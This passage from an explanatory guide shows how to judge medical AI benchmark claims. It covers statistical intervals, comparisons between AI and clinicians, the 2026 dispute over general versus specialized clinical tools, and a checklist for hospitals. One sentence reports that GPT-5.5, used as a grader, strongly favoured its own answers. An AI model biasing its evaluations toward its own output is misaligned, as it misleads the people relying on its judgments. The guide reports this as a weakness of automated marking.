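standard error = √(35 + 15 − (35 − 15)² / 541) / 541 = 1.3 points

The interval is now 1.2 to 6.2 points, which favours the company. But this calculation treats all 541 items as independent, although they come from only 109 patients. With about five items per patient and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the interval widens to between −0.1 and 7.5 points, so the lead is no longer clear.

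A statistician would resample whole patients, as with the agreement figures, and recalculate the difference between the two systems each time. If a few clinicians each marked many answers, the statistician should repeat the calculation, resampling clinicians instead of patients. Company brochures rarely include either of the resulting intervals, but the company can calculate both from results it already has.

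Even a clear lead may apply to only one kind of item. Zhao and colleagues ranked ten systems on written scenarios, which state the question, and on laboratory reports, which do not:

| System | Rank on written scenarios | Rank on laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 7 | 1 |

Across all ten systems, the rank correlation was 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its interval ran from −0.51 to 0.73, so ten systems are too few to show whether the order carries over. Warner and colleagues found a similar change in rank with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which came first among 61 models on tasks with a checkable answer but eighth among the 12 they tested on open-ended tasks. The hospital should ask for the score on the items closest to how it plans to use the system.

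### Comparisons with clinicians

A company can claim that its system matches doctors only if the doctors answered the same items from the same record, with the same time and tools. If any of these differ, the company can still report its system's score, but it should not claim that the system matches doctors.

When an AI system and doctors work from different records, that difference can determine which of them scores higher. For example, a system that reads the discharge history has hindsight that the doctors who first saw the patient lacked.

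A comparison between AI and doctors also depends on which tools the doctors had. In the cardiology study, the guideline's own formula came close to the senior cardiologists' answers, and a physician with a risk calculator might have done as well as the AI. The study is good evidence for using the formula, but weaker evidence that AI judges risk better than doctors.

The time doctors get in a comparison should match the setting the claim is about. If a system is meant to help in a ten-minute appointment, ten minutes is a fair limit for the doctors, and the claim should be limited to doctors in ten-minute appointments. The doctors' experience also affects what a score shows. GPT-5 scored 82.1% on cancer staging and junior radiologists scored 77.0%, which does not show how it compares with senior radiologists. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* warns that where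 specialists are few and workloads heavy, AI that equals the local clinicians may only be matching a weak baseline.

Most hospitals will keep their doctors, so they need to know whether a doctor does better with the system than without it. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that Megan Stevenson, who studies algorithms in the justice system, makes the same point.

### The 2026 dispute over general and specialized tools

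In June 2026, Nature Medicine published a comparison by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They tested two AI tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and other news reports describe three tests:

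- 500 licensing-examination questions from MedQA
- 500 conversations from HealthBench, with three AI models marking the answers
- 100 questions that physicians had really asked, with 12 physicians rating the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on all three tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on the examination questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, the general models scored 77.0% to 88.0%, and the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

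Critics questioned the choice of tests. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, peer reviewers had already objected that general models train on the answers to the public questions, and the researchers added the 100 real questions in response. HealthBench has a different weakness, because most of its conversations are with patients and the clinical tools are for doctors. Monnerat, in *Frontier AI Takes the Lead in Clinical Benchmarking, but Real-World Questions Persist*, adds that the researchers ran the clinical tools through a browser and did not assess citation quality. Brett Beaulieu-Jones and Shamim Nemati replied in Nature Medicine that the limited benchmarks restrict what the comparison can show.

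The 100 real questions are the best part of the design, but the researchers published only a sample of them, so UpToDate's owners objected that nobody could reproduce the result. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had wanted access to its system for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

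Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result the same month. They used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June. They showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without naming the systems, and asked them to choose the better answer on each of five qualities. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four qualities.

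| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12 from one institution | 149 from 36 states |
| How they judged | Rated each answer alone on a four-point scale | Chose between two answers |
| Qualities judged | Correctness, clarity, completeness, safety | Accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking, completeness |
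| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the winner was the kind of tool that the physicians had sent the questions to. Doctors may take different questions to different tools, so each set probably suited the tool it came from. The choice of which qualities to rate may also have affected the results. OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 38.8 points, on source quality, which Vishwanath and colleagues did not rate.

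The source of the questions cannot fully explain the reversal, because both studies also used HealthBench. When AI models marked the HealthBench answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence by about 17 points. When physicians chose between answers, OpenEvidence was the only system with a positive win difference on all five qualities. The studies used different samples of questions and accessed OpenEvidence in different ways, but the marking method probably accounts for some of the reversal.

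Feng and colleagues had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The models often ranked the other systems differently from the physicians but generally agreed with them on the best one, so automated marking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The evidence for OpenEvidence's lead also has serious limits. OpenEvidence recruited and paid the physicians, and only 149 of the 12,000 it emailed (1.2%) completed the study. They spent a median of 127 seconds reading two long answers and making five judgments in each comparison, which is enough time to form a preference but not to check a dose against its source. They agreed little with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.23 to 0.38 on four qualities and 0.09 on ease of checking. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably lowered its ratings.

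Both studies also tested specific versions of the systems. Developers have since replaced the general models, and OpenEvidence has no version number, so a hospital cannot tell whether the product it is offered is the one that physicians rated. The results do show that many peers of OpenEvidence's users like its answers. Neither study gave a system a patient's full record, so neither shows which tool would notice the old scan report.

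### From scores to patient care

A score can predict performance only on the kinds of problems the benchmark contains. Rajkomar and colleagues compared the 18,707 consumer questions in their six benchmarks with visits to American doctors' offices. Managing a long-term illness was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions but the main reason for 39% of the visits. Preventive care made up 2.7% of the questions but 23% of the visits. Only 139 questions (0.7%) concerned high blood pressure, and 110 (0.6%) contained text copied from a medical record.

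People may ask a chatbot about different things from those they see a doctor about, so a benchmark's mix of questions need not exactly match the mix in doctors' offices. But the difference can change a score considerably. A system that is right on 60% of questions about long-term illness and 90% of the others scores 88% with the benchmarks' mix and 78% with the mix in doctors' offices. Rajkomar and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a profile of its questions, so that readers can correct for this difference.

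*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how well benchmarks predict clinical performance. It compares 702 results for 85 models, drawn from 168 published studies, with the models' scores on standard benchmarks. MedQA predicted the results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Benchmarks correlated more closely with one another, at about 0.79 on average for the medical ones.

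The 0.59 mostly measures how well one test predicts another, because most of the "clinical" results came from written cases (38.6%), quizzes (22.8%) and board examinations (16.2%), and 66% were multiple-choice. MedQA scores predicted results on examination questions better than results on written cases, and were even worse at predicting how well models communicate with patients or extract information from records.

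Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores, because nobody had published them. They calculated the correlation separately for each task, with only 3.6 models per task on average. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the 0.59 is an average of many crude values. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of about 0.54, almost as high as MedQA's. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and that alone could produce much of the correlation.

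Studies of people using AI show more directly how far a score can be trusted. In a randomized study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. The models' score without users would have badly overstated their value to patients.

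Results with clinicians are more encouraging. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, took part in the study. The randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, in which AI assistance improved written management plans, did not measure patients' outcomes.

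Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of the tools in the dispute improves patients' outcomes. A hospital can begin to collect this evidence from its own records. It can run the system on new cases without showing doctors the answers, have clinicians review a sample, and then compare doctors who have the system with doctors who do not.

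### A one-page checklist

A hospital, regulator or reviewer can ask these questions of whoever reports a score. If they cannot say which version of the AI they tested or who wrote the answer key, the score should be set aside. If there are other warning signs, it deserves less weight.

| Check | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The decision, the user and the setting | "Clinical reasoning", with no decision named |
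| Version | The exact version, the test date, and whether web search was on | A model that the developer has since replaced |
| Contamination | The score on items newer than the training data | Only public examination questions |
| Shortcuts | The score after someone removes or changes the deciding fact | A score that barely moves |
| Cases | Their source, the cut-off time and the mix of patients | Discharge summaries, or no published mix |
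| Labels | How many clinicians, how often they agreed, and when they last checked the sources | One clinician, or clinicians who saw the AI's answer first |
| Marking | Agreement between the grader and clinicians on the deciding criterion | A grader that is also one of the systems under test |
| Stability | Several runs, and an interval for the lead that keeps each patient's items together | One run, or a lead whose interval includes zero |
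| Relevance | Separate scores for the intended use and for dangerous answers | A single total |
| Doctors | Their experience, and the record, time and tools they had | "Better than doctors", with none of these |
| Interests | Who chose the questions, and who recruited and paid the raters | The seller did both |
| Care | A study of clinicians or patients using the system | Test scores alone |
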